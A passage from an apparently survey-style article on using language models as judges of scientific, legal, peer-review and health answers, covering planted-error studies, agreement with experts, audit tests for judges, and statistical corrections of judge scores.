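The setup may also understate what judges can do. They had to give a verdict without reasoning first, and their only options were "certain" or "uncertain" that the answer was correct. Some of Claude's false alarms may therefore be ordinary caution. The study included no judge newer than 2025 and used short factual questions, which are very different from research, so the experiment is worth repeating with a current model and scientific arguments.

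### Planted flaws in scientific summaries

*YESciEval* (D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch, 2025) planted errors in scientific text. Four open models from 2024 answered 421 research questions by summarising the abstracts of relevant papers. The same four models then acted as judges, scoring each answer from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, with the abstracts in the prompt.

For every criterion, the team made a subtly altered and an extremely altered version of each answer. For correctness, they made the subtle version by appending a sentence from another answer in the same field, so an answer about nitrogen fixation in the Pacific might end with a sentence about the Atlantic. For the extreme version, they appended a sentence from a news report on the 2024 Olympic basketball final.

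The table gives average scores for 22 biomedical answers before and after an extreme alteration:

| Criterion and alteration | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness: basketball sentence added | 4.95 → 3.91 | 4.73 → 4.68 | 5.00 → 1.00 |
| Coherence: basketball sentence added | 4.95 → 2.50 | 5.00 → 4.64 | 4.91 → 1.00 |
| Conciseness: every sentence repeated in other words | 4.95 → 1.41 | 4.45 → 2.27 | 3.82 → 1.00 |
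| Cohesion: sentences shuffled | 4.95 → 4.05 | 4.95 → 4.77 | 4.68 → 4.41 |

Inserting text about basketball into a biomedical summary hardly changed Llama 3.1 8B's scores. D'Souza and colleagues call this optimism bias, a tendency to score generously whatever the text contains. The larger Qwen model did give the altered summary lower scores, most clearly on coherence.

They trained the small Llama judge in two stages to correct this. It first learned to imitate the four models' evaluations of unaltered answers, which on its own made it score more generously. They then trained it on pairs of good and bad evaluations to make the good one in each pair more probable relative to the bad one. An evaluation counted as good if it gave an extremely altered answer a score of 1, or a subtly altered answer a score of 3 or lower.

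When the second stage used only altered answers, the judge became too harsh and gave every unaltered answer in the table's sample a score of exactly 3 on all nine criteria. Adding unaltered answers to the pairs fixed this. The final judge scored most unaltered answers above 4 and gave most of the extreme versions a 1.

The judge improved, but probably only on some kinds of error. After training, it still gave 4.41 for cohesion to answers whose sentences were in random order. The sports text used in both training and testing came from a single news report, so the judge may have learned little more than to give a 1 when basketball appears. A test with new kinds of error would show whether it became more critical in general.

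It is also doubtful that 1 is the correct score. On the study's scale, a 4 for correctness means the answer represents the abstracts accurately with minor exceptions, which fairly describes a good summary with one stray sentence. Qwen's 3.91 may be closer than the trained judge's 1.00 to the score an expert would give. We know for certain only that the altered version should score lower than the original. Counting how often it does, as Ji and colleagues did for SciStyleBench, avoids choosing a correct score.

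### Knowledgeable answers with invented references

An answer can be correct and still be ungrounded if the sources it cites don't exist or don't support it. *CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025) studied this with questions users had asked a climate chatbot. The models had to answer in up to 500 words and give a working link for every piece of evidence. They had no web search, so they had to recall the links from training.

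Forty climate researchers, mostly PhD students and postdocs, compared the answers in pairs. The LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared them too, using a rubric for each question that senior climate scientists had edited. A program also tested every link and told the judge which ones led nowhere. The table gives the resulting Elo ratings:

| Source of the answers | Experts: knowledge | Experts: citations | Judge with link check | Judge without link check |
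|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1067 | 1244 | 1144 | 1087 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1078 | 808 | 1019 | 1321 |
| GPT-5 | 975 | 970 | 1157 | 1230 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 970 | 1043 | 968 | 1055 |
| People assisted by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 831 | 842 | 945 | 749 |

The experts rated o3 equal to Claude Opus 4.1 for knowledge but last for citations. About a quarter of o3's links were invented, and Huebscher and colleagues put the range for references at 10% to 25%. They describe the best models' knowledge as matching or exceeding that of people with PhD-level training. People produced the human answers in that comparison by editing a weaker model's drafts, so the study doesn't show how experts would have done alone.

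The ratings imply that Claude Opus 4.1 beats o3 in 67% of comparisons with the link check, but loses 79% of them without it. Experts also rated Claude well above o3 overall, so a judge without the check would have disagreed with them about which model was better. The cause would be missing information rather than faulty reasoning, because a simple program can check whether a link works, but nobody can tell just by reading it.

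Even with that information, the overall strength of an answer sometimes influenced the judge's rating on a specific criterion. GPT-5 supplied no images, yet the judge rated it 905 for images, compared with the experts' 633. Huebscher and colleagues suspect that the judge has difficulty penalising an answer that is otherwise good.

Checking that a link works also doesn't establish that the page supports the claim, which is what the citation metrics for research reports try to measure. Up to half of the sources were inaccessible, for instance behind a paywall. The share of unsupported claims could therefore be much higher than the share of dead links.

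### What a trusted reference can fix

The usual remedy for missed errors is to give the judge a reference answer. This works best when the judge lacks the knowledge to find the answer or makes mistakes in its working, as GPT-4 did in Zheng and colleagues' mathematics test. Tu and colleagues also had a language model decide which answers were right by comparing them with known ones. That comparison is easy when the answer is a date or a name.

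The benefit of a reference shrinks as the answer gets longer and the verdict more complex. In DeepResearch Bench, a reference report brought only a small gain. In Mao and colleagues' study, every judge had a complete solution with a points scheme, yet the best judge still missed the expert's score by two or more points on a quarter of the student solutions. A reference shows what a correct solution contains but not how severely to treat departures from it, so the prompt also needs the grader's rules about skipped steps and follow-on errors.

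Source texts similarly help only if the judge checks each claim in the answer against them. The judges in D'Souza and colleagues' study had enough abstracts to see that basketball was not among the findings, but the smallest judge still gave the altered answers nearly full marks.

References can even make a judge less strict about grounding. Huebscher and colleagues noticed that when their judge had the question's rubric, it often gave high scores to claims that matched the rubric but had no valid source. Without the rubric, it was stricter and treated unsupported claims as absent. This is an impression from reading the judge's explanations, not a measured effect, but it is plausible that a judge would give less weight to a missing source when the rubric already confirms the claim. Scoring correctness and support separately would keep a high score on one from hiding a low score on the other.

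A reference might also lead a judge to reject a correct solution that takes a different route. None of Gemini's 64 large errors on student work fell into the category for disputes over valid alternative methods. This is reassuring for school mathematics, where most problems have only a few sensible solutions, but it may not hold for research questions, which can have many.

### Why research questions rarely have a reference

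The reference answer to an open research question would be the result of the research, so nobody can write one for a new hypothesis until someone has tested it, and by then the judge's opinion is no longer needed. Bao and colleagues added the author's own hypothesis to some prompts. This is only a partial substitute, because it describes what one scientist expected, and a judge that relies on it will favour ideas that resemble it.

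Good references take a lot of work to produce, even for questions that the literature can answer. To build their rubrics, Huebscher and colleagues collected 1,330 candidate answers and 8,654 pairwise preferences for about 30 questions on each of six topics, and six senior academics then oversaw the final versions. The scientists also had to correct drafts that were overconfident because published papers report positive findings more often than negative ones, a bias that can affect any reference drawn from the literature.

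The rubric writers worked from answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash and the people it assisted, so the rubrics quickly became outdated. Removing the rubrics from the judge's prompt changed the ranking only in the lower half, where those answers were. The rubrics did little to separate the stronger models, whose mistakes the writers had never seen.

Scientists had also classed 29% of the questions as actively debated. For these questions, a rubric can include the positions and evidence that a good answer should cover, but not the right conclusion. A judge can use this partial reference to catch a misquoted number, an invented source or an omitted objection. Experts still have to judge whether the answer draws the best conclusion from the evidence.

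## Law, peer review, health and teaching: where judges match experts and where they do not

If scientific answers are unusually hard to judge, LLM judges should match experts better in other fields. Two 2026 studies, one on teaching contract law and one on peer review, found high agreement, but an earlier study in dietetics and mental health found a gap similar to the one in science. The studies also differ in design, which explains much of the contrast.

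### Contract law professors

For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited sixteen professors, from fourteen US law schools, who teach contracts from the same casebook. The professors wrote questions of the kind students ask in office hours, and the team selected 40. Some are about a case or a doctrine. Others are hypothetical, such as whether someone who promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race can revoke the offer when the swimmers are halfway. The rest are about policy, such as why contract law disfavours punitive damages.

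Each professor answered ten questions written by colleagues, with about three minutes for each and no research. Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google system that had access to the casebook, answered the same questions. The professors then made 2,918 blind comparisons, choosing the answer they would rather give a student, with no ties allowed. They preferred the AI answer to a colleague's 75% of the time. They flagged 12% of the professors' answers as harmful to learning, compared with 3.5% of the AI answers.

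Salinas and colleagues wanted to rank newer models without asking the professors again, so they tested whether Llama-4 Maverick, a 2025 model, could replace them. For each professor, they took the pairs that this professor had judged and removed the professor's own vote. They then worked out which answer most of the remaining voters preferred, and checked how often the professor and the judge had each picked it. The judge matched the majority as often as the most aligned professor did, and more often than most of the others. (The paper plots these rates but doesn't state them.)

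This is agreement on individual pairs, not on a ranking, but a majority is easier to match than a single vote. Two professors agreed on roughly 70% of the pairs that compared Gemini with a colleague. By the formula used for SciArena, a perfect judge would match a single professor's vote up to 82% of the time and the majority of three professors up to 91%. On average, nearly four professors saw each pair, so setting one aside typically leaves three voters.

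As with Goel and colleagues' research plans, a strong preference for one side makes the majority easy to predict. If each professor independently picked the AI answer 75% of the time, a rule that always picked it would match a majority of three 84% of the time, while a single professor would match it 67% of the time. Real votes aren't independent, so the real gap is smaller, and the rule doesn't work for pairs of two AI answers. Still, a judge could equal the best professor on the human–AI pairs without being able to tell a good human answer from a bad one, and a kappa would show whether this judge can.

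Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors share a professional standard, because they agreed with each other more than their common preference for AI answers requires. Their test can't support this. For each pair, they compare the observed agreement with

$$L = |1 - 2p|$$

where $p$ is the share of voters who chose the AI answer. But the observed agreement can never be lower than $L$, whatever the voters do. Four people flipping coins would agree with each other 50% of the time on average, while $L$ would average 37.5%.

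A better baseline is the agreement expected from independent votes, which is 63% (0.76² + 0.24²) given the 76% preference for Gemini. The professors agreed about 65% of the time on hypotheticals and on doctrine, 68% on cases and statutes, and 77% on policy. Policy was the only category where they agreed much more often than their shared preference for AI would predict, and it had just ten questions.

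The professors may have agreed partly because they shared a preference for longer answers. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had 1.9 times the odds of winning, which raises an even chance to 65%. An LLM judge with the same preference would agree with the professors for reasons that have little to do with law. However, length and other surface features didn't explain all of the AI systems' lead.

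After this check, Maverick judged 42,652 new comparisons. It ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and the professors last, and put Gemini 3.1 Pro below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Salinas and colleagues suggest that Google may have stopped optimising its models for teaching, but the judge may also be wrong. They rightly trust the broad pattern more than the exact order of closely ranked systems, because their validation included only one pairing of AI systems, Gemini against NotebookLM. The professors preferred Gemini in about 60% of those comparisons, and the judge ranked the two in the same order. The judge's matching rate on those pairs alone would be better evidence of its ability to rank new models than the combined result is.

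Maverick was also tested in SciArena-Eval, where it matched only 57.5% of researchers' votes on scientific answers, little better than chance. The same model looks like a leading expert in the law study, so a more capable judge can't be the reason for the better result there.

### Peer reviews written by AI

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI-written peer reviews with human ones from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on papers before their authors submit them to a journal. The data cover 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews. In a survey, 88% of responding authors rated the human review they received as high or very high quality.

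Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts, and GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, compared each AI review with the human one in both orders. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in 132 of the 134 pairs, while its verdicts on the other two were inconsistent between the two orders. Three former journal editors also judged ten pairs each and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 verdicts. Turner's *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (2026) points out that the editors didn't know one review in each pair came from an AI.

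The judge and the editors clearly agreed on the overall winner, but that does not show that they agreed on each review. Sina's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives agreement rates of 80% between editors and 87% between the editors and GPT-5.5, and concludes that the editors agreed with the AI judge more than with each other.

But 87% is 26 out of 30, which is exactly what a judge would score by choosing the AI review every time, with a kappa of zero. We can reconstruct the editors' votes from the published figures if we assume that all three saw the same ten pairs. Sina adds that one editor never chose a human review. Together with the 80% agreement, this means that the editors were unanimous for the AI review on seven pairs and favoured it by two to one on two more. On the remaining pair, two of the three preferred the human review, and GPT-5.5 apparently did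 not. This is the only pair on which following the majority meant choosing the human review, and one pair is too few to evaluate the judge.

The editors are also an imperfect standard. They read the two reviews but not the manuscripts, so they couldn't tell whether a criticism was correct. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, relays other researchers' objections that the editors may not have known the papers' fields, that nearly all of the papers were quantitative, and that an LLM had generated the dimensions used to compare the reviews.

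King and Worthington ruled out some simpler explanations for the judge's preference. Sina reports that the AI review won all 44 comparisons between reviews of similar length. Claude also rewrote the human reviews in its own style while keeping their arguments. None of the rewritten reviews won, and their average score fell from 5.93 to 5.87 out of 10, so style made almost no difference in this controlled rewrite, which is the kind SciStyleBench uses. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs when it also received the full manuscript.

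The best evidence that the judge picked the right winner comes from a factual check that doesn't depend on preferences. King and Worthington had a model check individual claims in the reviews against the manuscripts. A claim counted as wrong only if the manuscript contradicted it, for instance when a reviewer said robustness checks were missing but the manuscript included them. The model marked 152 of 956 human assessments as wrong (15.9%), against 57 of 1,039 from a version of Claude without web access (5.5%).

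In a test with planted errors, this checker caught all 258 statements altered to contradict the manuscript and raised no false alarms on 258 true ones. People rechecked 90 of its verdicts and agreed with 87. But checking statements against a manuscript is a much narrower task than choosing the better review, and the planted contradictions may have been easier to spot than mistakes reviewers make naturally.

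So the AI reviews were probably better overall, at least in accuracy, but that doesn't show that GPT-5.5 could recognise a case where the human review was better. King and Worthington cite two other 2026 comparisons, with conflicting results. In one, human reviewers at *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In the other, two editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. A judge that always favours the AI review would do badly wherever human reviews are better.

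### Dietitians and clinical psychologists

Szymanski and colleagues found much lower agreement in 2024. They used GPT-4 to judge pairs of answers, one from GPT-4o and one from the older GPT-3.5-turbo. When the prompt told GPT-4 to act as an expert in the field, it agreed with dietitians 68% of the time and with psychologists 64% of the time. Without that instruction, the rates were 64% and 60%.

Two dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time, and two psychologists 72%. If the judge's agreement rates were measured against individual votes, a perfect judge would have matched 75% to 85% of the dietitians' votes and 72% to 83% of the psychologists'. Errors by the judge would then account for 7 to 17 of the 32 percentage points it missed in dietetics, and 8 to 19 of the 36 in mental health.

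The judge may be responsible for more of the disagreement, however. All the published rates of agreement between the judge and people on overall preference are multiples of 4%, which suggests that the researchers combined the votes into one verdict for each of the 25 questions. Combining ten votes removes most individual errors, so disagreement among the experts would explain fewer of the judge's mismatches. Each rate would also have a margin of error of about 18 points, and the expert prompt would have changed the result on only one question in each field.

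Szymanski and colleagues also asked members of the public to judge the same pairs. GPT-4 with the plain prompt matched them 80% of the time in both fields. Only the raters changed, so this comparison directly tests whether expertise widens the gap. If each question counts once, the judge matched the public on 40 of 50 questions and the experts on 31. This suggests that expertise does widen the gap, but the evidence is much weaker than the paper's p-value of less than 0.0001 implies.

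The experts' explanations suggest several causes of the disagreement, some of which concern knowledge. A dietitian rejected an answer that blamed carbohydrates alone for raising a health risk, and a psychologist objected to one that gave a user a probable diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed such problems and repeated details from the answers instead.

Other explanations for the disagreement concern the purpose of an answer. GPT-4 tended to rate detailed answers as clearer, while the experts wanted short, plain answers that a client could use. One psychologist noted that too much information might make a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder worry more. Another preferred an answer that simply told the person to get help, rather than one that gave a full overview of diagnosis and treatment. GPT-4 and the experts agreed on some things, such as the value of referring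 people to a professional.

GPT-4's explanations are weaker evidence of why it chose as it did, because the researchers asked for them after it had chosen. The agreement rates for separate criteria are also very uncertain. The expert prompt lowered agreement on clarity in mental health from 70% to 40%, but that seems to be a change of three questions out of ten.

### What could explain the higher agreement

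| | Contract law | Peer reviews | Dietetics and mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Llama-4 Maverick (2025) | GPT-5.5 (2026) | GPT-4 |
| Judge–expert agreement | Level with the best-aligned professor | 87% | 68% and 64% |
| Distance in quality | Large: AI beats professors 75% of the time | Large: AI wins 87% of editors' verdicts | Unknown: two models, no win rate given |
| Agreement between experts | About 65–77%, by type of question | 80% | 75% and 72% |
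| Checkable answer | For some questions | For claims about the manuscript | For facts, less so for tone or fit |
| Judge compared with | Majority of the other professors | Single editors' verdicts | Apparently one combined verdict per question |

The best-supported explanation is that judges match experts more often when the answers differ more in quality. Hwang and colleagues' judge matched experts almost twice as often when comparing the best system with the worst as when comparing the two best. In law, most of the human answers were much worse than the AI answers, perhaps because of the three-minute limit. In peer review, Sina reports that GPT-5.5 never chose the human review, even in the 28 pairs where a highly rated human review came closest to the AI review. The law and peer-review studies therefore provide little evidence about pairs of similar quality, on which judges do worst in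 science.

The agreement in law and peer review may also depend partly on which texts the experts happened to prefer. In both studies, most or all of the pairs compared a human text with an AI text, and the experts usually preferred the AI text, so a judge that always favored AI writing would have agreed with them most of the time. The same judge would have mostly disagreed with the experts in LitReview Arena, who usually chose the human drafts.

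Agreement among the experts doesn't explain the pattern. The dietitians agreed with each other about as often as the law professors did, and SciArena's researchers agreed more often than either group, at 82%. Yet Maverick agreed with the researchers much less than with the professors.

Comparing the judge with a majority vote probably raised its agreement in law, but we don't know by how much. Salinas and colleagues could use their existing data to find out by comparing the judge with individual votes. If Szymanski and colleagues also combined their experts' verdicts, majority voting can't fully explain the difference between the two studies, because their judge still did poorly.

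Whether having a checkable answer affects how well judges match experts remains untested. The law professors agreed most on policy questions, which rarely have a single right answer, so experts can agree even when a question has no checkable answer. But the law study doesn't report the judge's agreement by type of question, and the dietetics and mental health study has only about ten questions per criterion. A test would need checkable and open questions from the same field, with answers equally far apart in quality.

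## Auditing a judge and correcting its scores

Agreement between a judge and experts depends so heavily on the systems, the question and the format that a published agreement rate can't show whether the judge will work on a new benchmark. Researchers have to check that on their own material, with a modest number of expert labels. They can also use those labels to correct the judge's average scores, which sometimes changes which system scores highest.

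### Could the judge replace one of the experts?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether using the judge is as good a choice as hiring one more annotator. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same 50 to 100 items, and it works as follows:

1. Set one expert aside. For each item, measure how well the judge's label fits the remaining experts' labels, and how well the absent expert's label fits them. For categories, the fit is the share of the remaining experts who gave the same label.
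2. Work out $\rho^f$, the share of items on which the judge fits at least as well as the absent expert, and $\rho^h$, the share on which the expert fits at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. Subtract an allowance $\varepsilon$ from the expert's share, because experts cost more than judges. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
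4. Run a t-test of whether $\rho^f$ exceeds $\rho^h - \varepsilon$ by more than chance would explain. If it does, the judge wins against that expert.
5. Repeat this for every expert, with a stricter threshold to allow for the several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the judge and the absent expert fit the others equally well on 70 of 100 items, the expert fits better on 18 and the judge on 12. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.82 and $\rho^h$ is 0.88. The expert is ahead by 6 points, but the allowance is 20, and

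$$t = \frac{0.06 - 0.20}{0.055} = -2.6$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.006. The judge wins, although the expert was closer to the other experts more often. With an allowance of 0.2, a win means only that the judge isn't much worse.

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024, among them GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two of the six couldn't read images, so only four took part on the two visual tasks. These are the results without examples in the prompt:

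| Dataset | Task | Annotators | Judges that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Compare chat answers | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| SummEval | Rate summaries | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| LGBTeen | Rate emotional support for queer teenagers | 4 experts | 2 of 6 |
| Framing | Label how climate articles frame the issue | 4 trained | 5 of 6 |
| 10k Prompts | Rate the quality of prompts | 13 trained | 2 of 6 |
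| Lesion | Score features of skin lesions | 6 trained | 2 of 4 |
| WAX | Name the relation between two words | 8 crowd workers | 2 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A | Label sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-S | Infer a review's star rating | 10 crowd workers | 6 of 6 |
| KiloGram | Describe abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | 1 of 4 |

Judges passed in 2 of 18 attempts against experts, 9 of 16 against trained annotators and 14 of 22 against crowd workers, even though the allowance was largest for experts. The tasks also differed, so expertise may not fully explain the gap. MT-Bench has only about two labels per item, so leaving out one expert leaves only one person to compare with. On SummEval, part of the problem was how the judges used the scale. When the prompt included four graded examples, two judges beat more than half of the experts on average, in repeated samples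 of 100 items.

Whether a judge passes can also depend on which feature it has to label. On the skin lesions, every model passed on colour, but they struggled with shape, such as whether a border is irregular.

The SummEval results also show why the test should be used alongside a conventional measure. The small model Mistral 7B had the highest average $\rho^f$ (0.62), although its scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.12. GPT-4o correlated at 0.54 and had a $\rho^f$ of 0.48. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to unbalanced labels. If most summaries deserve a 5 for fluency, a judge that gives 5s will often match the experts without distinguishing good summaries from bad ones.

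### A version for scattered votes

On platforms like SciArena, many people each label a few items, so there's no fixed panel from which to leave one person out. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), by the same three authors and others, describes a successor for such data. For each item, the test draws three human labels and replaces one with the judge's. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human and mixed panels over many random resamples of the items. The judge passes if the results clearly show that the replacement raises disagreement by less than 10%. If the human panels have an alpha of 0.60, for example, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha must stay above 0.56 with the judge included.

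Judges available in 2026 still pass on some datasets and fail on others. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and with step-by-step reasoning the models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%). The rate rises to 47% if each judge uses the best of up to five prompting methods, but this figure is inflated because it takes the best of several attempts on the same items. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one method, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17.

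One of the datasets, a set of photographs, has known correct labels, so it can show whether the test accepts the right judges. The test accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. This is good evidence for the test, though labelling photographs is much simpler than judging research.

About 100 items were often sufficient for the test. Omar and colleagues recommend it only where human alpha is at least 0.2, because a judge that answers at random can start to pass when alpha falls below 0.1. Expert agreement on some scientific questions is close to the recommended minimum. The two experts who compared research questions for non-obviousness had a kappa of only about 0.21.

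Both tests treat the experts' shared view as the truth, and each gives a single result for the whole dataset. A judge can therefore pass and still favour one of the systems on the benchmark.

### Correcting a pass rate with the judge's error rates

Suppose a judge passes 70% of a system's answers. Expert labels on a sample show that it accepts 90% of good answers and rejects 60% of bad ones, so it wrongly accepts the other 40%. If $\theta$ is the true share of good answers, the judge's pass rate must be

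$$0.90\,\theta + 0.40\,(1-\theta) = 0.70$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives 60%. In general, with $p$ for the judge's pass rate, $q_1$ for the share of good answers it accepts and $q_0$ for the share of bad ones it rejects,

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.70 + 0.60 - 1}{0.60 + 0.90 - 1} = 0.60$$

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to LLM judges and added confidence intervals that reflect the uncertainty in both the test set and the expert labels. Without a correction, this judge's scores would be too high for any system whose true rate is below 80% and too low for any system above that.

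The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts good and bad answers equally often. Here it is 0.5, so a true gap of ten points between two systems shows up as five points in the judge's scores. The correction restores the gap to ten points, but it also doubles the noise.

The correction therefore fails when the judge is weak. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large mark answers to professional-level multiple-choice questions. On Gemma 3 12B's biology answers, J was only 0.09, and its confidence interval included zero. Dividing by 0.09 would turn a one-point error in the pass rate into an eleven-point error.

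It also fails when the judge's error rates differ between systems but the researcher uses one set for all of them. On Qwen 2.5 7B's biology answers, the same judge had a J of 0.38. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the values were 0.18 and 0.53. In mathematics, that judge had a J of 0.64 for one system and 0.67 for the other, so using the same error rates for both was more defensible.

An invented example shows how correcting one system's score with another's error rates can make a comparison worse. System A, from above, has a true rate of 60% and a pass rate of 70%. System B is better, at 65%, but its answers are terse, so the judge accepts only 80% of its good ones, along with 40% of its bad ones. B's pass rate is then 0.65 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.40 = 66%. Correcting it with A's error rates gives 52%. B is five points better than A, but it appeared four points worse before the correction and appears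 eight points worse after it. Fiedler found a similar reversal in the real data, where the estimate of a positive difference was confidently negative.

The remedy is to measure J separately for each system and report the difference with its confidence interval. An interval that includes zero isn't enough to justify using the same error rates for every system, because the sample may have been too small to detect a difference.

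### Correcting an average with the judge's average miss

Another correction needs no error rates, and it works for scores as well as yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose a judge's mean score is 0.70 on all of a system's answers. On a random sample of them, experts give an average of 0.58 and the judge 0.69. The judge is 0.11 too generous on the sample, so the corrected mean is 0.70 − 0.11 = 0.59. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, and a more flexible form of it is

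$$\hat\theta = \bar{y}_{\text{experts}} + \lambda\,(\bar{j}_{\text{all}} - \bar{j}_{\text{sample}}) = 0.58 + \lambda\,(0.70 - 0.69)$$

The result is 0.59 with $\lambda = 1$. With $\lambda = 0$, it is the experts' average, 0.58, because the judge's scores are not used. Researchers choose the $\lambda$ that makes the estimate most precise, so a poor judge gets little weight. The judge's scores contribute only a small adjustment for how the sample differs from the full set.

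The correction fails when the labelled answers aren't a random sample of the answers under test. Suppose the judge from the previous example now grades a system whose true rate is 50%, so it passes 65%. The researcher reuses an older set of labels, in which experts accepted 75% of the answers. The judge would pass 77.5% of those, so it appears to overstate the pass rate by only 2.5 points. Subtracting 2.5 points from 65% gives a corrected score of 62.5%, far above the true rate. The error-rate formula gives (0.65 + 0.60 − 1)/0.50 = 50%, which is correct. Lee and colleagues found the same contrast in simulations where the share of good answers changed but the judge's error rates did not.

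Labeling a fresh random sample of answers from every system avoids the problem and makes the average-miss correction the safer choice for comparing systems. The error-rate formula is better suited to old labels, provided the judge's error rates are the same on the new answers as on the old ones.

Both methods make the average score more accurate, but they don't show which individual answers the judge got wrong, so they can't help a researcher choose which hypothesis to test next.

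### How many expert labels a judge can save

If experts have to label a sample anyway, the judge is worth using only if it adds precision. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove how much it can add. Let $r$ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. With a random sample of expert labels and any number of judge verdicts, no unbiased method can do better than multiplying the number of expert labels by

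$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

They then show that $r^2$ is at most 0.5 when the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it grades. The judge's verdicts can then at most double the effective number of expert labels, so 200 expert labels plus a million judge verdicts are worth no more than 400 expert labels.

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge accepts 90% of the correct answers and rejects 90% of the incorrect ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge rejects nine of the ten incorrect ones and nine of the 90 correct ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. Only expert labels can show what share of the rejections is wrong, so collecting more verdicts from the judge doesn't help.

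In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with models from 2023 and 2024, the gain from yes-or-no verdicts was below a factor of two, and often well below, except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The theorem allows larger gains when judging is much easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could multiply the effective number of labels by up to four. Such a judge may be realistic for checking whether a citation exists, but is doubtful for deciding whether a hypothesis is promising.

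The judge that passed 70% of answers illustrates how much the method matters. Suppose experts label 200 random answers, accept 120 of them, and the judge grades a very large number:

| Use of the 200 expert labels | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Average the experts' labels and ignore the judge | ±6.8 points |
| Error-rate correction | ±10.7 points |
| Average-miss correction with the best $\lambda$ | ±5.7 points |

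The error-rate correction is less precise than leaving the judge out unless the judge is accurate enough. Lee and colleagues show that a judge equally accurate on good and bad answers must get at least about 85% of each right. None of the seven judges they assessed was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena votes, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. The correction is also more worthwhile when one set of labels can be used to evaluate many systems.

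For scientific preferences, the gain from adding a judge's verdicts to expert votes may be very small. On SciArena, o3's verdicts correlate with researchers' votes at roughly 0.30, if o3 chose each of the two answer positions about equally often. At that correlation, adding o3's verdicts would multiply the effective sample size by 1.10, the equivalent of adding 20 votes to a sample of 200.

### Checks that need no experts

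Consistency is easy to test. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had judges compare all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders. One measure is the share of pairs on which a judge's preference changes when the order is swapped. The other is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a coherent ranking, with ties allowed. For instance, if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in both orders, reversing its preference on one pair is enough, which changes two verdicts, one for each order.

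The six answers came from models of very different ability in the easy version, but all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard version. Inconsistency was roughly three times as high in the hard version, where even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, failed to keep a stable preference in nearly a quarter of cases. Having the judge write its own rubric first reduced reversals by 16%, which suggests that some reversals came from applying different standards to different pairs.

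The scores a judge gives two answers separately can also contradict its choice when it compares them directly. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, found such conflicts in 23% of pairs with Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024. Their count includes pairs with equal scores but a winner in the direct comparison, so a coarse scale produces many conflicts. The remedy is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If a judge gives a 4 a probability of 60% and a 5 a probability of 40%, the expected score is 4.4. For another answer, with 90% and 10%, it is 4.1. Both answers would otherwise have received a 4. Expected scores on a finer scale reduced the conflicts to 15% of pairs.

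Feng and colleagues argue that judges can be assessed by their consistency instead of against human labels. Across thirteen judges, their measures of consistency correlated at about 0.8 with accuracy on LLMBar, a benchmark that includes attractive but wrong answers, and at nearly 0.9 with accuracy on RewardBench 2. They also found that people contradicted themselves on a third of the pairs in complex tasks.

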